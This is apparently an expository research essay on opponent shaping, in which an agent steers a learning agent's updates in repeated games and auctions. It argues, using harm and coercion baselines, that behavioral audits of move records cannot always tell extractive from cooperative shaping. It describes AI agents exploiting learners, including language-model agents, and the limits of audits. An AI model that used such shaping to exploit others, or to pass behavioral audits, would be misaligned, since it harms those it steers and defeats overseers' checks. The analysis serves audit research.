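# Why behavioral audits cannot separate extractive from cooperative shaping of learners

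## Shaping a learner and auditing the shaper

In opponent shaping, one agent, the shaper, chooses its moves partly for their effect on what another agent, the learner, will learn. A learner is a program or person that changes its behavior in response to the payoffs it receives. The term "opponent shaping" comes from machine learning, and the two agents need not be enemies. Researchers developed shaping largely to get self-interested programs to cooperate, and found that it also works for exploiting them.

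This could matter in online advertising. Advertisers can hand their bidding to software that learns from past auctions, and a search engine can change its reserve price, the lowest bid it accepts, between auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) cite evidence that most bidders on Bing behave much as a standard class of learning algorithms would, and note that search engines don't generally publish their formulas for reserve prices. A seller that knows the buyer is learning can set today's price to influence tomorrow's bid. An outsider trying to tell whether the seller had done this at the buyer's expense might have little more than a log of bids and prices.

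### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual small model for such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and collect these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player scores exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and score 0, though each would have scored 1 if both had cooperated.

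When the same two players play repeatedly, each can base its next move on what has happened so far. A policy is a complete rule for doing this. The best-known policy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 1 every round, while one who always defects earns 2 in the first round and 0 in every round after that. Over a long game, even a player who cares only about itself does better by cooperating.

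Many shaping experiments use policies hardly more complicated than that. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) represents a policy as five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Its payoffs are those in the table, each reduced by 2.

### Learners and regret

A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. After each game it works out which small change to its policy would have raised its own payoff if the other side's policy had stayed the same, and it takes a step in that direction. In symbols, with $\theta_k$ for the learner's policy in game $k$, $\pi_k$ for the other agent's policy and $V^L$ for the learner's payoff,

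$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta} V^L(\pi_k, \theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the partner cooperates half the time regardless of what the learner does. Cooperating then earns the learner 0 on average and defecting earns it 1, so each update makes cooperation rarer. Against tit-for-tat in a long game, updates can push the learner toward cooperation instead. In both cases it ignores the possibility that the partner will change policy in reply. When two naive learners meet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting on each other, as Foerster and colleagues found.

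Another branch of the field defines learners by how well they do, whatever their method. Let $r_{i,t}$ be what action $i$ would have paid in round $t$, and let $i_t$ be the action the learner actually took. Its regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t} \right),$$

the gap between the best single action in hindsight and what the learner got. A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round shrinks toward zero or below. Take a learner that cooperated for 100 rounds with a partner that cooperated in 60 of them. It earned 60 − 40 = 20. Steady defection against the same moves would have earned 120, so its regret is 100. In the prisoner's dilemma every round of cooperation adds exactly 1 to regret, which means that a no-regret learner choosing between the two single moves must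 end up defecting almost all the time.

Computing regret "against the same moves" assumes that the partner would have made those moves whatever the learner did. Suppose the partner had been playing tit-for-tat and both sides had cooperated for all 100 rounds. The learner earned 100, and by the formula its regret is again 100, because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 200. But a real defector would have met retaliation from the second round on and earned 2 in total. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that ordinary regret compares the learner with a situation that could never arise, in which the other side reacts to the learner's original moves while the learner plays something else. The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the learner with what a fixed action would have earned once the other side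 had reacted to it. In the tit-for-tat example, the policy regret is zero.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs cases in which any play that keeps one of the two measures low makes the other high. It also proves that this conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms whose behavior doesn't change sharply in response to the last few moves. A shaper need not use such an algorithm. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) takes policy regret as the natural benchmark against opponents that adapt strategically.

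### What commitment earns, and what steering can add

The common measure of how much an agent can get out of a learner is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the agent can earn by committing to a strategy to which the other side then best responds. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets each driver's payoff at 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A driver who can commit to going straight makes swerving the other's best reply, so the Stackelberg value is 4. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, commitment doesn't help because the other player defects whatever the agent does, and the value is 0.

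Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an agent facing a no-regret learner can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value in a long enough game. Their proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is at least matched by some alternative in every case, which rules out the one-round prisoner's dilemma. They also showed that the agent can sometimes do considerably better than the Stackelberg value, using a game like this one (the shaper's payoff comes first):

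| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper: Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Shaper: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.1 stands in for a quantity that Deng and colleagues let shrink toward zero. The shaper profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the shaper commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the shaper loses 2 a round. If it commits to playing Bottom exactly half the time, the learner is willing to play Right, but the shaper's gains and losses cancel, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

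Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, with ties going the shaper's way, and the shaper plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100. During the first 100 rounds the learner settles on Left, which builds up a lead of 10. Ten rounds of Bottom erase that lead. For the remaining 90 rounds the learner plays Right, because Mid is still recovering from a total of −100. The shaper earns 180 over the 200 rounds, or 0.9 a round, and the learner earns 0.

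The learner's regret in this example is zero, since no single action would have earned it more than 0. But it could have gained 90 by playing Mid every time it played Right. Swap regret measures how much an agent could have gained by consistently replacing each action it used with another. Formally, the maximum in the regret formula is taken over all such replacement rules, not just over single actions. Deng and colleagues proved that a learner with low swap regret limits the shaper to its Stackelberg value, up to an amount that vanishes per round. A no-regret learner with only two actions automatically has low swap regret, so the example needs three.

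Many popular algorithms resemble the learner in the example. Braverman and colleagues call them mean-based because they rarely choose an action whose average past reward is well below the best action's.

### How a shaper differs

An agent that looks only at the current game picks the policy that pays best against the learner as it is now. A shaper maximizes its return over the whole course of the other's learning. If $V^S$ is the shaper's payoff, its objective over games 0 to $N$ is

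$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} V^S(\pi_k, \theta_k),$$

where the learner's next policy $\theta_{k+1}$ depends on the shaper's current policy $\pi_k$. What the shaper plays today therefore enters the sum twice, through today's payoff and through everything the learner does afterward.

Suppose a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma starts out cooperating unconditionally. Defecting against it earns 2 a round while it keeps cooperating. Suppose also that the learner takes ten games to become a steady defector if the other agent always defects. Adding up the average payoff per round over 100 games, an agent that always defects gets at most 20, while one that plays tit-for-tat can keep the learner cooperating and get 100. A purely selfish shaper therefore has good reason to choose tit-for-tat, which also suits the learner. But the sum counts only the shaper's payoffs, so in other cases the learning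 path that maximizes it may be bad for the learner.

This line of research began with a method called LOLA. A LOLA agent computes a naive learner's next update and adjusts its own policy to influence that update. It needs the other agent's policy parameters, or an estimate of them, and looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the one-step limit by treating each game as a single move in a larger game, in which the shaper learns by trial and error what earns it reward over many of the other agent's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended the approach to language models. Lee and colleagues have since trained a shaper that, once deployed, needs only its own rewards and the moves it observes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues,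 2026) showed that shaping also works on an agent that updates no parameters and adapts only within a single game, from the history of moves.

The theory of play against no-regret learners developed separately, among people who study auctions and algorithms. Braverman and colleagues began it with a seller who lures a learning buyer into high bids by giving items away early on, then charges very high prices near the end, and so collects almost everything the items are worth to the buyer. Deng and colleagues extended the analysis from auctions to games in general. Most recently, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that planning such steering well is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best possible sequence of moves against a mean-based learner.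 This limits what a shaper can guarantee across all games, but it gives the learner little protection in a small game like the one above, where a good plan is easy to find by hand.

### Influence for good and ill, and the auditor's view

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, regards shaping as a dual-use capability. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, says that essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over what others learn, do or understand can likewise contribute to safety or to harm, depending on the circumstances. Punishment, for example, can serve coercion, but social norms collapse if nobody can punish violations. The Foundation concludes that developers should be very careful about advancing such capabilities while nobody can be confident of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the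 goals people intend. A misaligned system would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others.

If the same skill can help or harm, someone has to distinguish the two cases. One proposal in *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a Cooperative AI Foundation post about the work of Lu and colleagues, is to detect extortion. An extortioner plays conditionally so that the other side's best response gives the extortioner the larger share of the gains. Agents could then retaliate, refuse to interact further, or report the extortioner to a trusted enforcement agency, but all of these responses require a way to detect extortion.

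The most obvious way to tell whether an agent is shaping a learner extractively or cooperatively is a behavioral audit, which judges the agent from records alone, without access to its code, training or internal states. A record is the sequence of both agents' moves, and it includes payoffs only if someone supplies them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a record might be a few thousand pairs of letters, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

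An auditor who has such a record and the payoff table can calculate what each side earned, how often the shaper cooperated after each outcome that occurred, and how the learner's behavior changed over time. The auditor can also calculate the learner's regret and swap regret, because both hold the shaper's actual moves fixed. The auditor cannot calculate policy regret without further assumptions, because it depends on how the shaper would have responded to moves the learner never made. The record also doesn't show the shaper's objective, or how the learner would have developed with a different partner or with none.

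Extractive shaping, roughly speaking, moves value from the learner to the shaper, while cooperative shaping steers both toward a better outcome. The claim to be tested is that an auditor in this position sometimes cannot tell the two apart, because some records fit both.

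## What makes shaping extractive

A shaper can raise the two agents' total payoff and still leave the learner worse off. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a shaper gets the learner to cooperate in every round, while the shaper defects in a fraction $f$ of the rounds. The learner earns 1 when both cooperate and −1 when the shaper defects, for an average of $1 - 2f$. The shaper averages $1 + f$. Their total is $2 - f$ per round, which for any $f$ is more than the 0 they would get if both always defected. The learner averages 0.5 if the shaper defects in a quarter of the rounds, but −0.5 if it defects in three quarters, which is less than the learner would get if both always defected.

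Creating value and dividing it are therefore separate matters, and measuring either one takes a baseline, an alternative situation to compare with. Let $u_L$ and $u_S$ be what the learner and the shaper actually earned, and $b_L$ and $b_S$ what they would have earned at the baseline. The surplus is

$$W = (u_L - b_L) + (u_S - b_S).$$

In the outcome sense, shaping is extractive if $u_L < b_L$, and cooperative if $W > 0$ and $u_L \ge b_L$. Some shaping is neither, for example when it changes nobody's payoff.

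If the baseline is mutual defection, the shaper in the example is cooperative as long as it defects in no more than half the rounds. At exactly half, the learner earns 0 and the shaper takes the whole surplus of 1.5 a round, which still counts as cooperative because the learner has lost nothing. If the baseline is steady mutual cooperation, a single defection by the shaper makes the outcome extractive.

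### Outcome and purpose

"Extractive" can also describe the shaper's purpose. Shaping is extractive in the purpose sense if the shaper chose its moves in order to take value from the learner, so that the learner's loss was part of how the shaper expected to gain. Self-interest alone doesn't meet this test. A selfish shaper may play tit-for-tat because it gains more when the learner cooperates, and that plan doesn't depend on the learner losing anything.

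The purpose sense also needs a baseline, because planning to take value from a learner means planning to leave it with less than it would have had in some other situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) similarly defines the harm an AI system believes its decision will cause as an expected shortfall from a baseline decision.

The two senses often agree. A shaper that gets a learner to cooperate and then, as planned, defects in three quarters of the rounds is extractive in both senses if the baseline is mutual defection. A shaper that plays tit-for-tat so that both sides earn 1 a round, and succeeds, is not extractive in either sense.

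Shaping can have an extractive purpose without an extractive outcome if the plan fails. The seller studied by Braverman and colleagues gives items away early so as to charge a learning buyer very high prices later. If the sales stop before the prices rise, the buyer keeps the free items and the seller has earned nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Exploitation* (2001) describes a similar case, in which a sweatshop owner drives his workers ruthlessly to make a product that turns out to be worthless. The entry leaves open whether he has exploited them.

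A well-intentioned shaper can also leave the learner worse off. Suppose a shaper aims for steady mutual cooperation but cooperates only after the learner has cooperated twice in a row. The learner tries cooperating in ten separate rounds, never twice in a row, and then gives up. It has lost 10 and the shaper has gained 20, whereas both would have scored 0 by defecting throughout. Someone who saw only the totals might well take this for exploitation. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a similar medical example, in which a doctor prescribes a suitable drug but clearly harms the patient, who has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness.

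A shaper may foresee that the learner will lose without needing that loss for its plan, which falls between intending the loss and being innocent of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson holds that exploiters must gain unfairly and must also believe, or be negligent in not believing, that their gains wrong the other party. He argues that unfair deals are probably very common and that in most of them nobody knows which side is getting too much, so it would be odd to blame either. For a shaper built to maximize its own return, this kind of foresight may be easier to make sense of than a wish to take from the learner.

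### Six baselines

The most obvious baseline is the payoff the learner would have had without interacting with the other agent. For a bidder who could have bought nothing, that may be 0. Most payoff tables don't include this baseline. Adding 1 to all of the learner's payoffs in a game would leave its best replies, regret and play unchanged, but would change how those payoffs compare with not interacting. Studying the play therefore cannot reveal this baseline.

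What the learner could have taken with it if it had left also matters. The economist John Roemer proposed that a group is exploited if, among other conditions, it would do better by withdrawing from the wider society. He distinguished kinds of exploitation by the terms of withdrawal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Serfs would have gained by leaving with their own land and labor. For workers under capitalism, the test is whether they would gain by leaving with an equal share of society's transferable assets.

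A second baseline replaces the shaper with a naive learner, which keeps the relationship but removes the shaping. This comes closest to isolating the effect of the shaping, but the baseline can be easy to beat. Two naive learners usually end up defecting on each other in the prisoner's dilemma, so a shaper could defect in nearly half the rounds against a steady cooperator and still leave the cooperator better off than a naive partner would have.

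Economists might instead compare the learner's payoff with what it would earn in a stage-game equilibrium, a pair of strategies for a single round where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has one such equilibrium, mutual defection, but Chicken has three with the payoffs given earlier. The learner earns 4 in the equilibrium where it goes straight and the other driver swerves, 1 in the one where the roles are reversed, and an average of 2 in the one where each driver picks at random with equal odds.

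The learner's guaranteed minimum is the highest average payoff it can secure whatever the other agent does. The payoff table alone determines it. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0, from defecting, and in Chicken it is 1, from swerving. However, the best single action in hindsight always earns at least this much, so a no-regret learner's average payoff can fall below the minimum only by an amount that vanishes as the game goes on. With this baseline, no shaping of a no-regret learner over a long game would count as more than negligibly extractive.

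The Stackelberg outcome has a similar drawback. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) scores a steering agent by how far its earnings fall short of the Stackelberg value. That is a reasonable measure of the agent's success, but using the Stackelberg outcome as the learner's baseline builds in the shaper's full benefit from committing first. In Chicken, that baseline is 1, though the learner would have earned 3 if both drivers had swerved.

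Finally, the best response in hindsight is the most the learner could have earned against the moves the shaper actually made. This amount depends on whether the learner may replace its play with one fixed action, swap each action for another, or choose separately in each round. Like ordinary regret, all three versions have the weakness of holding the shaper's moves fixed.

### One game, many verdicts

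The three-action game of Deng and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. In the run described earlier, the shaper plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100, and ends with 180 while the learner ends with 0.

More generally, let the game last $T$ rounds, half of them Top and half Bottom, and let $\varepsilon$ stand for the 0.1 that Left pays the learner against Top. The lead that Left builds up takes $\varepsilon T/2$ rounds of Bottom to erase, and the shaper earns

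$$2\left(\frac{T}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon T}{2}\right) = (1-\varepsilon)\,T.$$

This approaches $T$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, consistent with the theorem of Deng and colleagues. The learner's total is 0 for any $\varepsilon$. The table compares that total with what the learner would have earned over the same 200 rounds under different baselines.

| Baseline | Learner's baseline total | Actual total compared with it |
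|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | 0 | equal |
| Stackelberg outcome (shaper mixes evenly) | 0 | equal |
| Best single action in hindsight | 0 | equal |
| Equilibrium (Top, Left) | 20 | 20 below |
| Naive partner that opens with Top | 20 | 20 below |
| Playing Mid whenever it played Right | 90 | 90 below |
| Naive partner that opens with Bottom | 199 | 199 below |
| Equilibrium (Bottom, Mid) | 200 | 200 below |

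The no-interaction baseline is missing because the game has no payoff for staying out. If that payoff were 0, the learner's payoff would again exactly equal its baseline.

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the shortfalls of 20 vanish and the 90 approaches 100, or $T/2$. The gap to (Bottom, Mid) stays at $T$.

If the baseline is the Stackelberg outcome, in which both sides get 0, the shaper has gained 180 and the learner has lost nothing. By the definitions above, this is cooperative shaping, and even a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If the baseline is instead (Bottom, Mid), where the shaper would have lost 400 and the learner would have gained 200, the same 200 rounds produced a surplus of 380 but left the learner 200 worse off, so the shaping is extractive.

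Even "the equilibrium" doesn't determine the learner's payoff. The shaper loses 2 against Mid whichever row it plays, so it can't gain by changing rows. Any mix in which it plays Bottom at least half the time therefore forms an equilibrium with Mid, and the learner's payoff across these equilibria ranges from 0 to 1 per round.

A baseline set by the naive partner is no more stable. Suppose the partner picks whichever row has the higher total so far and repeats its last move when the totals are equal, while the learner still breaks ties in the partner's favor. If the partner opens with Top, the learner settles on Left, the partner's totals stay equal, and the learner gets 0.1 a round. If the partner opens with Bottom, the learner moves to Mid after one round and stays there. The baseline therefore changes by 179 depending on an arbitrary first move.

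It seems harsh to judge the shaper against (Bottom, Mid), where it would have to give up 400 so that the learner could have 200. The 90 that the learner missed by playing Right instead of Mid is closer to what people usually mean by being misled. In each of those 90 rounds, the learner would have received 1 more from Mid, which it avoided because of losses caused by the shaper's earlier play. But if the learner had switched to Mid, the shaper would have received 2 less a round and might have gone back to Top, so the learner could not have counted on the 90 either.

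### Threats, offers and harm

Philosophers met this problem when they tried to say how a threat differs from an offer. Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" set the terms of that debate. Somewhat simplified, his account, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, is that one person coerces another by credibly claiming that an action will have a consequence that makes the action less attractive than refraining. The speaker must aim to prevent the action, and the other person must refrain partly to avoid the consequence. A shaper usually makes no claims, and the learner discovers consequences by suffering them. Most shaping therefore wouldn't be coercion in Nozick's sense, but the distinction between threats and offers still applies to it.

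"Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but the same words could be an offer from a drug company. A threat leaves the person who refuses worse off than they would otherwise have been, and an offer doesn't.

*Coercive Offers* sets out the philosopher Hillel Steiner's version of the test, which fits tit-for-tat well. Let $a$ be what the learner gets by complying, $b$ what it gets by refusing, and $n$ what it would have had without the proposal. Steiner counts the proposal as an offer if $a > b = n$, a threat if $n > a > b$, and a "throffer", a mixture of the two, if $a > n > b$. Over a long game against tit-for-tat, the learner gets about 1 a round by cooperating and about 0 by defecting.

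If the other agent would otherwise always have defected, the learner could have earned at most 0 a round, so tit-for-tat is an offer. If it would have cooperated unconditionally, the learner could have earned 2 a round by defecting, so tit-for-tat is a threat. If it would have cooperated at random in a quarter of the rounds, the learner could have earned 0.5 a round on average, so tit-for-tat is a throffer. *Coercive Offers* rejects Steiner's criteria because a recipient may prefer to refuse an offer, in which case $b > a$. This objection doesn't affect the example, where complying always earns the learner more than refusing.

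Nozick described his baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. They differ in Nozick's best-known case, in which an owner who beats an enslaved man every day proposes to spare him the next beating if he does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and most people would say the man acts under coercion.

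The same problem could arise in a market where every seller exploits buyers who learn. A seller that exploited them slightly less than the rest would count as cooperative under the statistical baseline.

When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr proposed always using the recipient's preference to set the baseline, but people can prefer almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would like to be paid for nothing, so under this proposal an ordinary warning to a shirker would count as coercion. A learner allowed to set its baseline this way in Deng and colleagues' game would presumably choose (Bottom, Mid).

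Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is the usual starting point for later work, chose the moral baseline. He counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means it would violate their rights. A bidding program has no obvious rights of its own, though the advertiser using it might have some under a contract or the auction's published rules.

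Wertheimer also argued that exploitation can benefit the exploited. A hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves her life. She is far better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. By the definitions above, the sale is cooperative compared with no interaction and extractive compared with a fair sale. The buyer in Braverman and colleagues' auctions is in much the same position, because it ends up paying almost exactly what the items are worth to it.

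Wertheimer thought that the choice between these two descriptions made little difference to the final moral judgment. That may be right for someone who knows all the facts, including what a fair price would have been, but an auditor who has to decide whether to report a seller must choose between them.

Work on harm gives the outcome sense its most exact form. On the counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, formulates it, an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. If $U$ is the person's actual payoff and $U_0$ is what the same person would have had under a default action, the expected harm is

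$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_0 - U)\right].$$

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but only the second kills patients who would have lived untreated (10% of all patients).

The formula counts losses without letting other learners' gains cancel them. If shaping leaves three learners 2 better off and a fourth 2 worse off, the average gain is 1, but the expected harm is 0.5, because one learner in four loses 2.

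The account has known difficulties, and two of them affect shaping directly. The first is that it seems to count every failure to help as a harm. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, yet few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues deal with this by adding a default level of well-being. On their definition, an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than some alternative would have caused. Robin had no claim to the clubs, so his default is life without them. If he were Batman's caddie and had received new clubs every season, the default would include the clubs, and keeping them from him would count as harm.

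This clarifies the dispute over (Bottom, Mid). A shaper that declines to lose 2 a round for the learner's sake looks like Batman keeping his golf clubs. If the learner's earlier partners had all played Bottom and the learner had come to rely on that, the case would look more like the caddie's. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults, and they regard this flexibility as a strength of their definition.

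The other difficulty is preemption, where a second cause would have done the same damage. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. On the simplest reading of the counterfactual account, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway. Likewise, a seller that exploits a learning buyer could argue that a rival would otherwise have done the same. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. The matching baseline for the buyer is an auction in which neither seller exploits it, but such an auction may never have been available.

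### Would a fair share do instead?

To judge whether the shaper took more than a fair share, we must first specify what is being shared. Raw payoffs are unsuitable because their zero point is arbitrary. In the game of Deng and colleagues, the shaper ends with 180 and the learner with 0, which looks entirely one-sided. Adding 1 to each of the learner's payoffs doesn't change how either side plays, but the learner then ends with 200 and appears to have come out ahead.

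The natural fix is to divide the surplus, but its size depends on which outcome is used as the baseline. If the two sides' payoffs are comparable and fairness means equal gains, the learner should have received 90 if gains are measured from the Stackelberg outcome, 100 if they are measured from (Top, Left), and 390 if they are measured from (Bottom, Mid), which is more than twice what the two agents earned together.

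Equal division has a further problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the desert hiker. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus from the water sale, so equal division would imply that she is exploiting the seller.

John Nash's bargaining solution is a more careful rule than equal division. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, measured from a status quo point, which is what each would have without an agreement. If a seller will take no less than $100 for her phone, a buyer will pay up to $200, and every dollar matters equally to each of them, the solution is $150. If a burglary then leaves the seller desperate for cash and willing to accept $60, the solution falls to $130, although the phone hasn't changed. A shaper might cause such a shift itself by first teaching the learner to expect defection and then splitting the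 gains from cooperation equally.

Wertheimer's own standard was the price that goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market without undue pressure or unequal information. This avoids comparing the deal with no deal, but it still uses a baseline, because the hypothetical market is itself an alternative situation. The standard might be usable for advertising auctions, but not for two agents playing Chicken, where there is no corresponding market.

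One version of the fair-share view, a fixed minimum, needs no counterfactual. Some philosophers hold that an exchange is fair if both parties gain enough to meet their basic needs. A regulator could similarly set a minimum payoff per round for the learner, and anyone with the payoffs could check whether it was met. But a fixed minimum measures how well the learner is doing, not whether the shaper took anything from it. With a minimum of 0.5 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners who defect on each other would both count as victims. A shaper that defected in a quarter of the rounds against a steady cooperator would pass.

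## The argument from identical records

The case for saying that an auditor sometimes cannot tell extractive from cooperative shaping has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A behavioral audit reaches its verdict from a finite record of moves, with payoffs if someone supplies them.
2. Whether shaping is extractive depends on what the learner would otherwise have earned (the outcome sense) or on what the shaper was trying to achieve (the purpose sense).
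3. Some pairs of possible worlds produce the same record, although the shaping is extractive in one and not in the other.
4. Whatever verdict a rule gives on that record, it gives in both worlds, so no rule can be right in both.

A world here means the whole situation, including things the auditor doesn't see, such as the shaper's plans and how the learner would have fared with another partner. Evidence identifies a property if no two worlds that differ in the property produce the same evidence. The argument is that records don't, in general, identify whether shaping is extractive. This conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they hold, and especially on whether an extractive world and a cooperative one could realistically produce the same records.

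### A game of 100 rounds

A learner and a shaper play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. The learner revises its policy only between games, and in this game it cooperates in every round. The shaper cooperates for 70 rounds and then defects for 30. The learner earns 70 − 30 = 40, and the shaper earns 70 + 60 = 130.

Suppose the learner keeps a separate policy for each partner, and the shaper has replaced an earlier partner. In one world, the earlier partner always defected and the learner had already learned to defect against it, so both would have scored 0 if they had continued. In another world, the earlier partner played tit-for-tat and the learner cooperated with it, so each would have scored 100 if they had continued.

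| What the learner would otherwise have had | Learner's baseline | Change for the learner | Change in the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 0 | +40 | +170 |
| A partner that reciprocated | 100 | −60 | −30 |

Under the definitions used so far, the shaping is cooperative in the first world and extractive in the second, yet both worlds produce the same 100 pairs of moves and the same payoffs. The classification depends on whether the learner's baseline is above or below 0.4 a round, and the moves provide no evidence about which it is.

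An auditor would be right to be suspicious of the switch at round 71. But even if everyone agrees on the baseline, they may not be able to tell why the shaper switched. One shaper might have planned from the start to defect once the learner was cooperating reliably. Another might be playing tit-for-tat with a faulty input that, from round 70 on, makes it read each of the learner's cooperative moves as a defection. It then retaliates for 30 rounds against defections that never happened. Both shapers make the same moves and reduce the learner's payoff by the same amount, but only the first intended to take anything from the learner.

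Even a player's complete strategy may not reveal why the player chose it, as an experiment with human players shows. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) analyzed the choices of 394 students who each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. At the start of each game, a student picked one of ten complete strategies. In the first and last games, the students also reported what they expected others to pick. Two students can both choose always to defect, one because she thinks the others choose among the ten strategies at random, the other because she thinks they will always defect. The first might hope to profit from people who cooperate unconditionally, while the second is protecting herself. Gill and Rosokha argue that strategy choices alone cannot clearly separate such types, and that the reported beliefs are essential. Purposes are different from beliefs,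 but they are at least as hard to observe.

### The same game, stopped at round 70

If the record stops at round 70, it contains only mutual cooperation, and each side has earned 70. A partner that will keep cooperating and a shaper preparing to defect would both leave this record. The auditor doesn't know what happens next, but 30 more rounds would show it. More rounds with this shaper would not reveal the baseline in the full game, because they would not show what another partner would have done.

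A selfish player can have good reason to leave this kind of record. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied a game of known length between two players who reason perfectly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. If each player is certain that the other is selfish, they defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round, so neither gains anything by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

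The result changes if the second player thinks there is some probability $\delta$ that the first can only play tit-for-tat. A selfish first player then gains by imitating a tit-for-tat player. If it defects after the other has just cooperated, it reveals that it is selfish, and both defect from then on. With the payoffs used here, it gets at most 2 from that defection and 0 afterward.

Suppose $n$ rounds remain, counting the current one. If the selfish player cooperates instead, it scores no less than −1 now, and Kreps and colleagues show that the later rounds are worth at least $\delta(n-2) - 5$ to it. Cooperating is therefore better whenever

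$$\delta(n-2) - 6 > 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > \frac{8}{\delta} + 2.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3, the selfish player is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while at least 29 rounds remain, which means through round 72 of a 100-round game. The bound is loose, so the imitation may well last longer. During those 72 rounds, the second player knows the payoffs, the length of the game and the initial odds of each type, but learns nothing from the first player's moves about which type it faces. An auditor who reads the same rounds with the same knowledge can't do any better.

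### How often the auditor must be wrong

An auditor who isn't sure can decline to give a verdict. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) work out how much this helps when the auditor is judging, before deployment, whether an update to an AI agent is safe. Their theorem applies equally to shaping.

Take a cooperative world and an extractive world that produce every possible record with the same probability. An audit rule receives a record, and perhaps some random numbers, and returns one of three answers: clear the shaper, flag it, or abstain. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so the answers do too. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities of clearing, flagging and abstaining. Clearing is the mistake in the extractive world, where it happens with probability $p$. Flagging is the mistake in the cooperative world, where it happens with probability $q$. Since $p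 + q = 1 - r$, the larger of the two is at least half of that:

$$\max(p, q) \;\ge\; \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds, and only a rule that always abstains is never wrong in either. Tossing a fair coin whenever the rule doesn't abstain gives exactly this minimum, so no analysis of the record can guarantee a lower error rate at the same rate of abstention.

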